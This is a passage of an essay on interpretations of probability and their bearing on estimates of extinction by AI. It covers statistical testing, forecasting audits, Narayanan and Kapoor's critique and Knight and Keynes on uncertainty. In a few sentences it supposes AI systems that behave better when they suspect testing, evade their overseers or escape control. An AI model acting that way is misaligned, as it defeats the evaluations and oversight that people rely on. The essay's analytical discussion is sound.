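| Significant result | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No significant result | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 drugs with a significant result, 80 work, which is 64%. A 5% error rate therefore doesn't make a significant result 95% certain to be right. In odds, the prior is 1 to 9 and a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the odds that the drug works become 16 to 9. The test provides only the likelihood ratio, and the prior has to come from somewhere else. If only one candidate in a hundred worked, the same result would leave a probability of about 14%, and if half of them did, about 94%.

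Even von Mises could accept the 64%, because here the prior is a frequency. Dawid adds that the 5% needn't refer to a long run. It could be the chance of a false alarm in this one trial if the drug is useless, and he regards the usual talk of "many hypothetical repetitions" as a psychological aid. Either way, the 5% is a probability of the result given the hypothesis, and people who want the probability of the hypothesis need a prior.

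Neyman's confidence intervals come with a similar guarantee. A method for calculating 95% intervals produces one that contains the true value in 95% of its uses, but this doesn't mean that someone who has seen the data should be 95% sure of a particular interval. For example, someone takes two readings from a thermometer that always reads exactly half a degree too high or too low, with equal chances. If the readings are 20 and 21 degrees, the temperature must be 20.5. If both are 20, it is either 19.5 or 20.5, and the person's rule is to choose the lower value. The readings differ half the time, and then the rule is always right. When they agree, it is right half the time. The rule is therefore right 75% of the time overall, but someone who has seen 20 and 21 should be certain of the answer.

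People can also demand a margin of error where none makes sense. Dawid discusses a 2007 argument by the psychologist Stephen Hart and two colleagues about software that predicts violence. They imagined a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time, and over 100 deals, between 66% and 82%. For a single deal, they calculated an interval of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the success rate in one deal can only be 0 or 100%, so no interval usefully describes it, even though the chance of winning is still 75%.

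The same difficulty arises when people ask for error bars on a P(doom), because there is no success rate to estimate. An interval such as "1% to 20%" must mean something else, perhaps the range of expert opinion or one person's imprecise credence.

### The held-out test

Students of machine learning usually meet a version of this idea in their first course. The standard assumption is that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution, such as an unchanging supply of skin photographs labelled with the correct diagnosis. The student trains a model on some of the examples and holds out the rest. The model's accuracy on the held-out examples estimates its accuracy on new ones from the same source.

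Suppose a model gets 9,300 out of 10,000 held-out examples right. The standard error of its 93% accuracy is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0026

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about half a percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval is 92.5% to 93.5%. This relies on an approximation that works well for large samples. A more cautious calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, applies to forecasts. It gives a margin for n examples of

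√(ln 40 / 2n)

where the 40 comes from allowing a 5% chance of error, split between the two directions. For 10,000 examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. For one example it is 136 points, which rules out nothing.

These formulas assume that the student chose the model before looking at the test examples. Someone who tries many models on the same examples and keeps the best will often pick one that was lucky. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, from a theory that Leslie Valiant began in 1984, allow for this. With M models to choose from, one such bound has a margin of

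√((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

For a million models and 10,000 examples, this margin is about 3 points. "Approximately" refers to the margin, and "probably" to the 95% chance that the sample isn't misleading. A large neural network has so many possible settings that this simple bound exceeds 100 points and is useless, which is one reason practitioners depend on held-out tests.

None of these margins applies to a particular photograph. Suppose 9,000 of the test photographs are sharp and 1,000 are blurred, and the model is right about 97% of the sharp ones and 57% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but a patient with a blurred photograph would be unwise to rely on that number.

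Extinction by AI is even less like a draw of this kind, because nobody has a stock of civilisations to draw from. The systems that people fear will also differ from today's, so even a perfect safety record so far would come from a different distribution. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, and they see it often, for example when a model that worked in one hospital fails in another. That experience gives them good reason to distrust extrapolations from current AI, whether alarming or reassuring.

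### What data can say about one case

Machine-learning models nevertheless give individual probabilities all the time, meaning probabilities for particular cases, such as Alice's chance of dying within twelve months. Dwork, Kim and colleagues point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) that if a model has only a few facts about each person, its prediction can stand for the share of similar people with that outcome. But modern models may use someone's whole genome or browsing history, which puts each person in a group of one, like von Mises's Mr. X.

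Dawid describes two approaches, one of which starts from groups and runs into the reference class problem. For example, in 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure seems to have come from a genetics company, which said that people with a mutation in either of two genes had risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70.

The other way is to let a forecaster give every case a probability, by any method, and then compare the forecasts with what happens. Suppose rain falls every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% will be right on average, but will fail a check of only the odd-numbered days. Dawid therefore requires the forecasts to match the outcomes on every subset of days that anyone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. He proved that if two forecasters with the same information pass all these tests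 over an endless series, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero.

This comes very close to giving each case a correct probability, without assuming that correct probabilities exist. But it works only in the limit, so a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, and no single case gets a definite value. More information would also lead to different probabilities, and no method is guaranteed to pass the tests whatever the weather turns out to be. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks. If asked about a prisoner's chance of reoffending, he would give the odds at which he would bet, and let others judge him by how well his forecasts had matched outcomes in general.

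Dwork and colleagues replace the endless series with a practical audit. Imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, some with real outcomes and others with outcomes generated at random from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted 70% chance "survives" with probability 0.7. The program passes if, for every test in an agreed family,

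|P(test accepts a real file) − P(test accepts a generated file)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. Suppose it is already settled that half the patients will survive, but no feasible calculation can identify them. A program that says 50% for everybody will pass, even though the "true" probabilities are all 0 or 1.

In the least strict audit, the board sees only the files. In the next, it also sees the prediction for each patient in them. In the two strictest, it can run the program on patients it chooses, or read the code. Under plausible assumptions about computation, Dwork and colleagues prove that programs able to pass these last two audits can require a very large amount of computation to build. They take this as a scientific reason for letting auditors query an algorithm instead of only showing them its past predictions.

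An audit of this kind has almost no power to distinguish a 10% forecast of extinction from a 1% forecast, because both concern the same single outcome. The chance of passing any test that looks only at this outcome differs by at most 9 percentage points depending on which forecast is right. If the right figure were 1%, a forecast of 10% would still pass an audit that allowed a margin of 0.09.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that when there are plenty of cases, a disagreement between two models can help improve them. Suppose two insurers have models of fire risk, and for the same 1,000 warehouses one model gives each a 20% chance of burning and the other gives 10%. The insurers check the records and find that 120 burned, or 12%. The first model's estimates were 8 points too high on average, so its owner lowers them by 8 points, which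 makes the model more accurate. The insurers then look for another large group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the squared error of one of the models, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of steps, with the two models nearly agreeing on almost every warehouse.

Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement but not truth. Nobody could tell from rainfall records whether every day has a 50% chance of rain or God chose the wet days at random before time began. The models may also still disagree about a few people, and Roth and colleagues suggest giving those people the benefit of the doubt or having experts look at their cases.

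The method requires both sides to accept the same data and to have many cases whose outcomes they can look up. Two people who disagree about extinction have one case and no outcome. They could come to agree in their forecasts on many related questions, such as how often AI systems evade their overseers, and still disagree about whether evasion leads to extinction.

Höltgen is a little more hopeful about single forecasts. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method that simplifies a situation and turns the result into a number. The numbers from a well-calibrated method are useful because they add up to roughly the number of events that will happen. A good record on a large sample is evidence about the wider population of cases. If a method's forecasts were too high by 20 percentage points on average over the whole population, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 would show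 an average excess below 5 points. Höltgen thinks a good record gives some reason to trust even a single new forecast, though more risk aversion may be sensible for a few grave decisions. However, the method has to have a record and the new case has to resemble the old ones, and most estimates of P(doom) meet neither condition.

### How frequentist is machine learning?

According to Roth and colleagues, "the perspective most familiar in machine learning and statistics" treats individual probabilities as the basic objects, so studying machine learning doesn't simply make people frequentists. A language model, for example, gives a probability to every possible next word in a text that may never have existed before.

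The field also has a strong Bayesian tradition. Two widely used textbooks, Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) and Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012), cover Bayesian methods at length. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights, the numbers that a network learns. Even researchers who never mention priors often use an equivalent. They commonly penalise large weights to stop a network from fitting noise. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, this is the same as looking for the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

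But using Bayesian methods doesn't commit anyone to giving a P(doom), as Masrani's example shows. Many applied Bayesians treat a prior as a modelling assumption, no more subjective than the choice of a straight line or a normal distribution, and check it against data.

The significance test is also less central to machine learning than to medicine or psychology. Many papers only report which model scored highest on a benchmark. A standard conference checklist, reproduced in *probly* (2026), accepts error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the main claims. It also asks authors to say what variation the error bars reflect, such as the split between training and test data or the random starting point of training. A researcher can satisfy it without running a Neyman–Pearson test. The checklist is evidence of what conferences want authors to report, but only weak evidence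 of what those authors believe about probability.

Bayesians and frequentists in machine learning both habitually test predictions on data the model hasn't seen. Someone used to doing this may not object to giving a one-off event a probability, but will want to know how well the source of that probability has predicted other events.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against P(doom) in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would demand evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people should also demand it for probabilities of extinction by AI. They consider three kinds of estimate.

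Inductive estimates rely on similar past cases, called a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, for example, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it could still count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit would.

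Deductive estimates rely on a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is smashing six busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, so he can put the chance of catching the man at exactly two-thirds. Scientists can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and by using data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computation human-level intelligence needs by estimating how much the brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this prediction far weaker than those about asteroids, and even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such a system.

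What remains are subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

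| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found mostly speculation that anybody might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

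The institute's surveys of the public are even less encouraging. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports that college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The two questions can hardly have measured the same stable credence. Experts may be less easily swayed, but the result is a reason to be wary of any survey that offers only percentages.

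### Can a track record show who is right about rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't support an unexplained estimate of extinction risk, even if skill on other questions carries over. Suppose forecaster A gives extinction a probability of 1%, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record. A may have earned that record on ordinary questions while greatly overestimating the probability of rare events.

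To show how hard this is to detect, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is better, but G's probability is wrong for only one event in a hundred, by no more than a percentage point. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, each would need about a trillion.

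The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the average difference in score is roughly ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. The random variation in an average over N forecasts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". This is too strong, because it depends on judging forecasters only by their overall scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If the true chance of each were 1%, the rule of three gives about a 95% chance that at least one would happen. A few hundred settled questions can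 reveal a gross overestimate if someone examines the low forecasts separately. Checking forecasts of 1 in 100,000 in the same way would take about 300,000 questions, and either check would show the forecaster's habits only on questions that can be settled.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These are plausible sources of bias. Their argument about incentives is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for saying 0% about something that happens. But a forecaster who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure will expect the best score from reporting the average,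 about 0.5%. By the axioms of probability, that average is also the forecaster's credence, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk they believe in.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion applies only to public policy. They don't object to estimating the probability of extinction as an academic exercise, and think companies may find such estimates useful. They also want governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record, as long as the question matters. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a combined estimate of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined matching human intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

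### What forecasters reply

Forecasters can answer that governments have to act on some view of the danger, and that "negligible" is just a vaguer estimate. They also don't accept that the tournament would be discredited if a repeat gave a different result, because estimates should change with the news. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. In those weeks, newspapers ran confident articles both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't.

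Forecasters also share Karnofsky's view that numbers help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and both consider a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives the attack a 1% chance and says it would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80% chance, so it would barely change their estimate. They have found a disagreement that time may settle. Numbers also let them check whether their own beliefs are consistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the probability of extinction, ten times the first person's total, so that person has to revise at least one figure. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if they had said only "negligible" and "more worried".

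This is a good argument for stating probabilities in discussion, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it. It is a weaker argument for a government acting on a particular P(doom). The Ukraine forecast concerned an event that would be settled within about a year, in a field where forecasters had been tested. Forecasters reply that people who have been right about the pace of AI progress deserve more trust about where it leads. Those people probably do deserve more trust about when very capable systems will arrive, but their record includes no cases of such systems either escaping control or remaining under it.

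Narayanan and Kapoor have since focused more on an alternative picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Choosing between these pictures of AI is partly a choice between Alexander's two reference classes, inventions and successor species.

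In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how quickly it affects the world. To manage the risks, they favour many kinds of defence, above all making society more resilient.

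In a note on Anthropic's measurements of how much of its work AI now does, Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of the tasks in most office jobs won't cause a sudden break, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify. But he sees a danger in AI that improves itself in a closed loop with too few points for human oversight. He calls this a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. Such a rule would restrict one kind of AI development, and the 2024 essay expressed reluctance to do that. But the argument for the rule is that people should stay in control, which doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

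## Risk and uncertainty in economics, from Knight to the AI debate

Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty, and people who object to P(doom) often appeal to this distinction in cases like extinction by AI. Frank Knight drew it in 1921 to explain why some firms make a profit when competition ought to prevent it.

### Why profit needs uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight treats profit as the difference between what a product costs to make and what it sells for. A firm agrees to wages and rents before it sells its product. If everybody could foresee the selling price, rival firms would bid for workers and materials until costs equalled that price, leaving no profit.

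Chance alone doesn't change this. Knight borrows the example of champagne producers, who always lose some bottles to bursting. Suppose it costs $10 to fill a bottle and 5% of them burst. A producer who fills 10,000 has 9,500 to sell, and breaks even at about $10.53 each. If 20% burst, the break-even price is $12.50. Either way, every producer knows the proportion, so burst bottles are a cost like corks, and customers pay for them. The owner of a single building can't average out fire losses this way, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can.

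Knight distinguished uncertainty that businesses can get rid of by grouping cases together, which turns it into a fixed cost, from uncertainty that nobody can get rid of this way. He concluded that profit must come from the second kind.

### Dice, buildings and factories

Knight separates three kinds of probability by where the number comes from. An *a priori* probability comes from calculation. If we know that a die is perfect, we can calculate that the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight calls it "merely ridiculous" to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. He adds that businesses almost never encounter this kind of probability.

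A statistical probability comes from records, since it would be ridiculous to work out from first principles how many buildings in a region will burn. Buildings are not alike as throws of a die are, so an insurer keeps dividing them into narrower groups and adjusting the rates by judgement. Knight thought that a die's chance of landing on six is "really" one in six, but that nobody would say with confidence that a particular building's chance of burning on a particular day "really" has any definite value. He also noticed that the sorting can go too far, because if a group contained only men who were exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances, they would presumably all die at the same moment and the group would have no death rate.

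Knight calls the remaining kind "estimates", and says that for these there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer considering a large extension to a factory. The manufacturer can do calculations with whatever can be measured, but the result is still a judgement. Nobody can calculate the probability that it is mistaken, and there aren't enough similar decisions to find that probability by counting. In the next chapter, Knight calls this kind "uncertainty" and the other two "risk".

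Extinction by AI clearly belongs with the estimates, but Knight didn't think the boundary was sharp. He wrote that there are "all gradations" between a well-sorted group of insured lives and a completely unique judgement, and that neither extreme is ever found in practice. People can always form a class of cases if they define "similar" loosely enough. They could count how many factory extensions have succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result.

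Knight thought it more promising to group decisions by the person who makes them. A manufacturer's decisions over a career may have little in common, but together they form a record, and people use such records to decide whom to trust. Forecasting tournaments now do this systematically. Knight added that we judge somebody's powers "in a more or less defined field of prediction", and Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a good record of forecasting elections is evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

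### The man at the urn

Knight comes closest to the subjectivist view when he discusses an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn contains both colors, and another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Is the chance of drawing a red ball 1/2 for the first man, or is it "really" 3/4, even though he doesn't know it?

Knight leaned towards the second answer. He thought that when we call a coin fair, we know that there is no reason to expect heads, rather than just being unaware of one. But he admitted that if the first man has to bet, he "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". De Finetti defined a credence by the bets a person would accept, so for him this is enough to give the first man a credence of 0.5 in red.

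In the next chapter, Knight goes further and concedes that there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty when only a single case is at issue. He says people express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and feel about it as they would about any other probability. He offers "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. Knight thought people form probabilities for one-off events all the time and objected only to treating them as objective, so he is a poor authority for the claim that people can't have them.

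His concession doesn't remove the difference that repetition makes. Suppose each man must set one price for 10,000 tickets, each of which pays $1 if a separate draw is red, and the ball goes back into the urn after every draw. Each man charges 5 cents more than he thinks a ticket is worth, so each expects to make $500. The man who knows the proportions charges 80 cents. He takes in $8,000, pays out about $7,500 and keeps about $500, and luck will rarely change this by more than $100. The other man charges 55 cents. He takes in $5,500, pays out about $7,500 and loses about $2,000. His errors don't cancel out, because all his bets depend on the same unknown proportion.

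A Bayesian can describe this and still give each draw a single probability. The ignorant man gives red a probability of 1/2 on every draw, but he doesn't regard the draws as independent, because one red ball makes it more probable that the urn is mostly red. Subjectivists can therefore explain why Knight's distinction matters commercially, but they can't turn the ignorant man's 1/2 into a number that an insurer could safely do business on.

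Extinction can happen only once. Knight thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a choice as isolated, because some gains and losses will offset each other over a lifetime. He allowed one exception, a decision that puts someone's whole fortune or life at stake. By his reasoning, whether a probability is measurable makes no difference to how someone should act in an isolated choice, and extinction is the clearest case of one. He added, though, that the size of the stakes should affect the choice, as should the odds.

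Knight did insist that people make two judgements, an estimate and an estimate of how good that estimate is. He suggested that someone's confidence is the product of the two. A manufacturer who sees an 80% chance of success, and is 75% sure that this assessment is sound, would then be 60% confident. But this overlooks the chance that the assessment is unsound and the extension succeeds anyway. If success would still have a probability of 40% in that case, the total is

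0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7

If the manufacturer has to decide now, they need only the 0.7. The separate judgement about how reliable that figure is matters when there is time to find out more.

### Keynes on weight and on not knowing

Keynes called this second quantity "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. In the chapter *The Weight of Arguments*, he says that the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it, whereas the weight of the argument depends on the total amount of evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In his own urn example, the chance of drawing a white ball is 1/2 if the urn is known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls. If nothing is known about the proportions, the chance is still 1/2, but the argument has less weight.

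This is the difference between Alexander's fair coin and his mysterious process, which both get 50%. Keynes said at the start of the chapter that he remained uncertain how much this difference mattered. Collecting more evidence before acting seems sensible up to a point, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop. Bayesian decision theory has since supplied one, which is to keep looking as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the expense and effort of searching. But that calculation also needs probabilities, including for what the search will find.

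Evidence can also leave people feeling that they know less. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, points out that Keynes sometimes thought of weight as knowledge relative to ignorance, and that new evidence may reveal ignorance nobody had noticed. In Dow's account of the financial crisis that began in 2007, defaults on risky American mortgages revealed such ignorance to lenders who had trusted their models. Similarly, a laboratory that discovered its AI systems behave better when they suspect they are being tested would learn something about the systems, but also that its earlier test results were less reliable than it had thought.

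Dow also explains that Keynes sorted probabilities into those that have a number, those that people can only rank, and those that they can't compare at all. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more probable than not. Even an insurance premium needn't reveal a probability. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London may quote a price for almost anything, but they only have to set it above any reasonable estimate of the risk.

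Keynes returned to the subject in 1937, in *The General Theory of Employment*, to explain why investment is so unstable. He says roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. His examples of uncertain things are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He writes that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about these, and adds, "We simply do not know."

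The list mixes very different kinds of question. Forecasters can build up a record on whether a war will start within a year, as with the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Nobody has a comparable record on the price of copper twenty years ahead, let alone on the fate of a social class. Extinction by AI within the century is much more like these last two.

Keynes adds that the need to act compels us "as practical men to do our best to overlook this awkward fact". We behave as if we had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. This is close to Savage's result, but Keynes sees it as a way of saving face. He says people do it by assuming that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices reflect a correct view of what is coming, and that the majority is probably better informed than they are. Because these assumptions have so little basis, opinion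 can change suddenly and violently.

The last habit is a problem for anyone who relies on the average P(doom) from a survey. If respondents took their numbers partly from each other, the average will look better supported than it is, and it may shift a lot when a few prominent people change their minds.

### What did Knight mean?

Econlib's *Knight's Life* lists Milton Friedman among Knight's students at Chicago. Friedman nevertheless rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in his textbook *Price Theory*, writing "I do not believe it is valid" in a passage that the British economist John Kay (2020) quotes in *Radical Uncertainty*. He followed Savage instead, and said that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". On this reading, Savage had shown that Knight was wrong to think some events have no probabilities.

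LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that Knight agreed people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. One cause of collapse is moral hazard, where insured people become careless because somebody else will pay. Another is adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy insurance. One reason a manufacturer can't insure a factory extension against failure is that the policy would remove the incentive to make the extension succeed.

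Kay finds this hard to take seriously, and in an article on the same theme he complains that economists had rewritten history so that Knight "had not meant what he so clearly said". But LeRoy and Singell seem to be right about half of their argument, because Knight did say that businesspeople form probability judgements about unique decisions, and that this fact "can hardly be overemphasized".

The insurance half is weaker. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, point out that markets can suffer from moral hazard and adverse selection without any uncertainty of Knight's kind. In the standard example, sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, but everybody agrees on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel think Knight was concerned with situations in which people don't know the possible outcomes. The parties to a house insurance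 contract can agree that the house either burns down or doesn't, but an entrepreneur starting a new kind of business has to imagine what might happen before estimating how probable each outcome is.

This describes many forecasts about AI well, but it reads too much into Knight's words. When he says there is no basis for classifying "instances", he means that there are too few similar decisions to count, not that the manufacturer can't list what might happen to the factory. He even allows that the original estimate may be a probability. The better evidence for Langlois and Cosgel is Knight's brief remark in the next chapter about events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

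On the plainest reading of Knight, people can have probabilities for unique events, but nobody can check those probabilities against a group of cases, so no market can turn the uncertainty into a cost. This reading makes Knight's view much closer to Savage's than Friedman thought. It also makes Knight less useful to critics of P(doom) who say the number is meaningless, though he still helps those who say nobody can check it.

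### What economists actually learn

Most of the theory that economists learn conflicts with Knight's view, which critics of P(doom) often mention, that some uncertainty has no probability. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008), in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, observe that economic models mostly assume that people have a probability for any event in question. Gilboa writes elsewhere that economics has embraced the maximisation of expected utility, with probabilities that may be subjective, "as the standard of rationality". He is a critic of that standard, so he has no reason to exaggerate its success.

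The graduate textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, presents subjective probability as a theory that reduces Knight's uncertainty to risk. It then uses an example of Ellsberg's to suggest that Knight's distinction between the two may have some merit. A student who reads the chapter in that order learns expected utility as the theory and Knight's distinction as a reservation about it.

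Knight's own book had a similar fate. According to Bhide's *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, its most lasting influence came from its analysis of perfect competition without uncertainty, which Knight had intended only as a step towards explaining profit. Lionel Robbins made the book a basic text at the London School of Economics because it set out standard price theory so clearly. George Stigler, another of Knight's students, thought the part about uncertainty lacked structure. Knight himself had warned that "no very satisfactory discussion" of estimates was possible.

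In *Embrace radical uncertainty*, Kay and King say that the other side won largely because its world was convenient to describe mathematically. That is probably part of the explanation. But Savage also had an argument about consistent choice, and Knight offered no rule for choosing without a measurable probability.

Economic models often require more of probabilities than Savage did. He let two people hold different probabilities for the same event, as long as each person's probabilities were coherent. Langlois and Cosgel remark that most models of people dealing with each other need probabilities that everybody shares and that match the real frequencies. Economists also treat the people in a model "as if" they had probabilities in order to predict what those people will do. An economist may therefore work with probabilities every day for years, yet have no practice in stating a personal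 one and refuse to give a P(doom).

### Radical uncertainty

Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, tried to revive the older view in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They use the term for uncertainty that people can't remove by looking something up or using a known probability distribution. Kay writes in his article that they reject the first step of the Dutch book argument, because rational people don't bet on most things and are usually right to say "I don't know". For example, if a stranger offers to bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed pack of cards and squirt cider in your ear, you should refuse, because the stranger must know something you don't.

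This is good advice about strangers, but a Bayesian would give it too, because the offer is evidence that the trick works and should raise your credence that you will end up with cider in your ear.

Kay also says it is "meaningless" to give a probability of 0.7 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because either it is the capital or it isn't. (The capital is Harrisburg.) He is willing to call it "likely", on the general rule that a capital is one of the principal cities. But Philadelphia is the largest city in Pennsylvania, and only about a third of American state capitals are the largest city in their state, so "likely" is wrong. A number would have helped to expose the mistake, because somebody who said 0.7 might have been asked where the figure came from, and might then have counted how many capitals are their state's largest city.

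Kay's pandemic example is better. Before 2020, Kay and King had written that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that didn't yet exist. Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. It would be more accurate to call the question useless than senseless, since no government needed an answer for one city and one month. Governments did need to know whether to expect a serious pandemic every thirty years or every three thousand, because this affects how many masks and hospital beds are worth paying for.

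Kay recommends choosing a plan that would survive a wide range of surprises, rather than trying to calculate the best one. He borrows two ideas from engineering. Modularity means that one part of a system can fail without bringing down the rest, and redundancy means keeping more capacity than seems necessary. Before the financial crisis, banks and their regulators treated both as waste. This approach is an alternative to estimating probabilities, and people who disagree about the probabilities can often agree on the precautions. But spare capacity costs money and no system can be prepared for everything, so someone still has to decide which surprises to prepare for. That is hard to do without at least a rough idea of which are more probable.

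### Cowen's agnosticism about AI

The economist Tyler Cowen brought this way of thinking to the AI debate in the spring of 2023 with *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. So when people predict extinction, he refuses to argue on their terms. He instead recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely, and ends by urging people to "take the plunge".

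Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, names the argument and reduces it to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it will be fine. As a counterexample, he imagines that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates. The first relies on the low rate at which past inventions have killed everybody, and Alexander answers it with his rival count of successor species. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities and so has about a 1% chance, but like the principle of indifference, this depends on how somebody lists the possibilities. The third relies on the assumption that a danger has no probability until somebody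 proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus outbreak who said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

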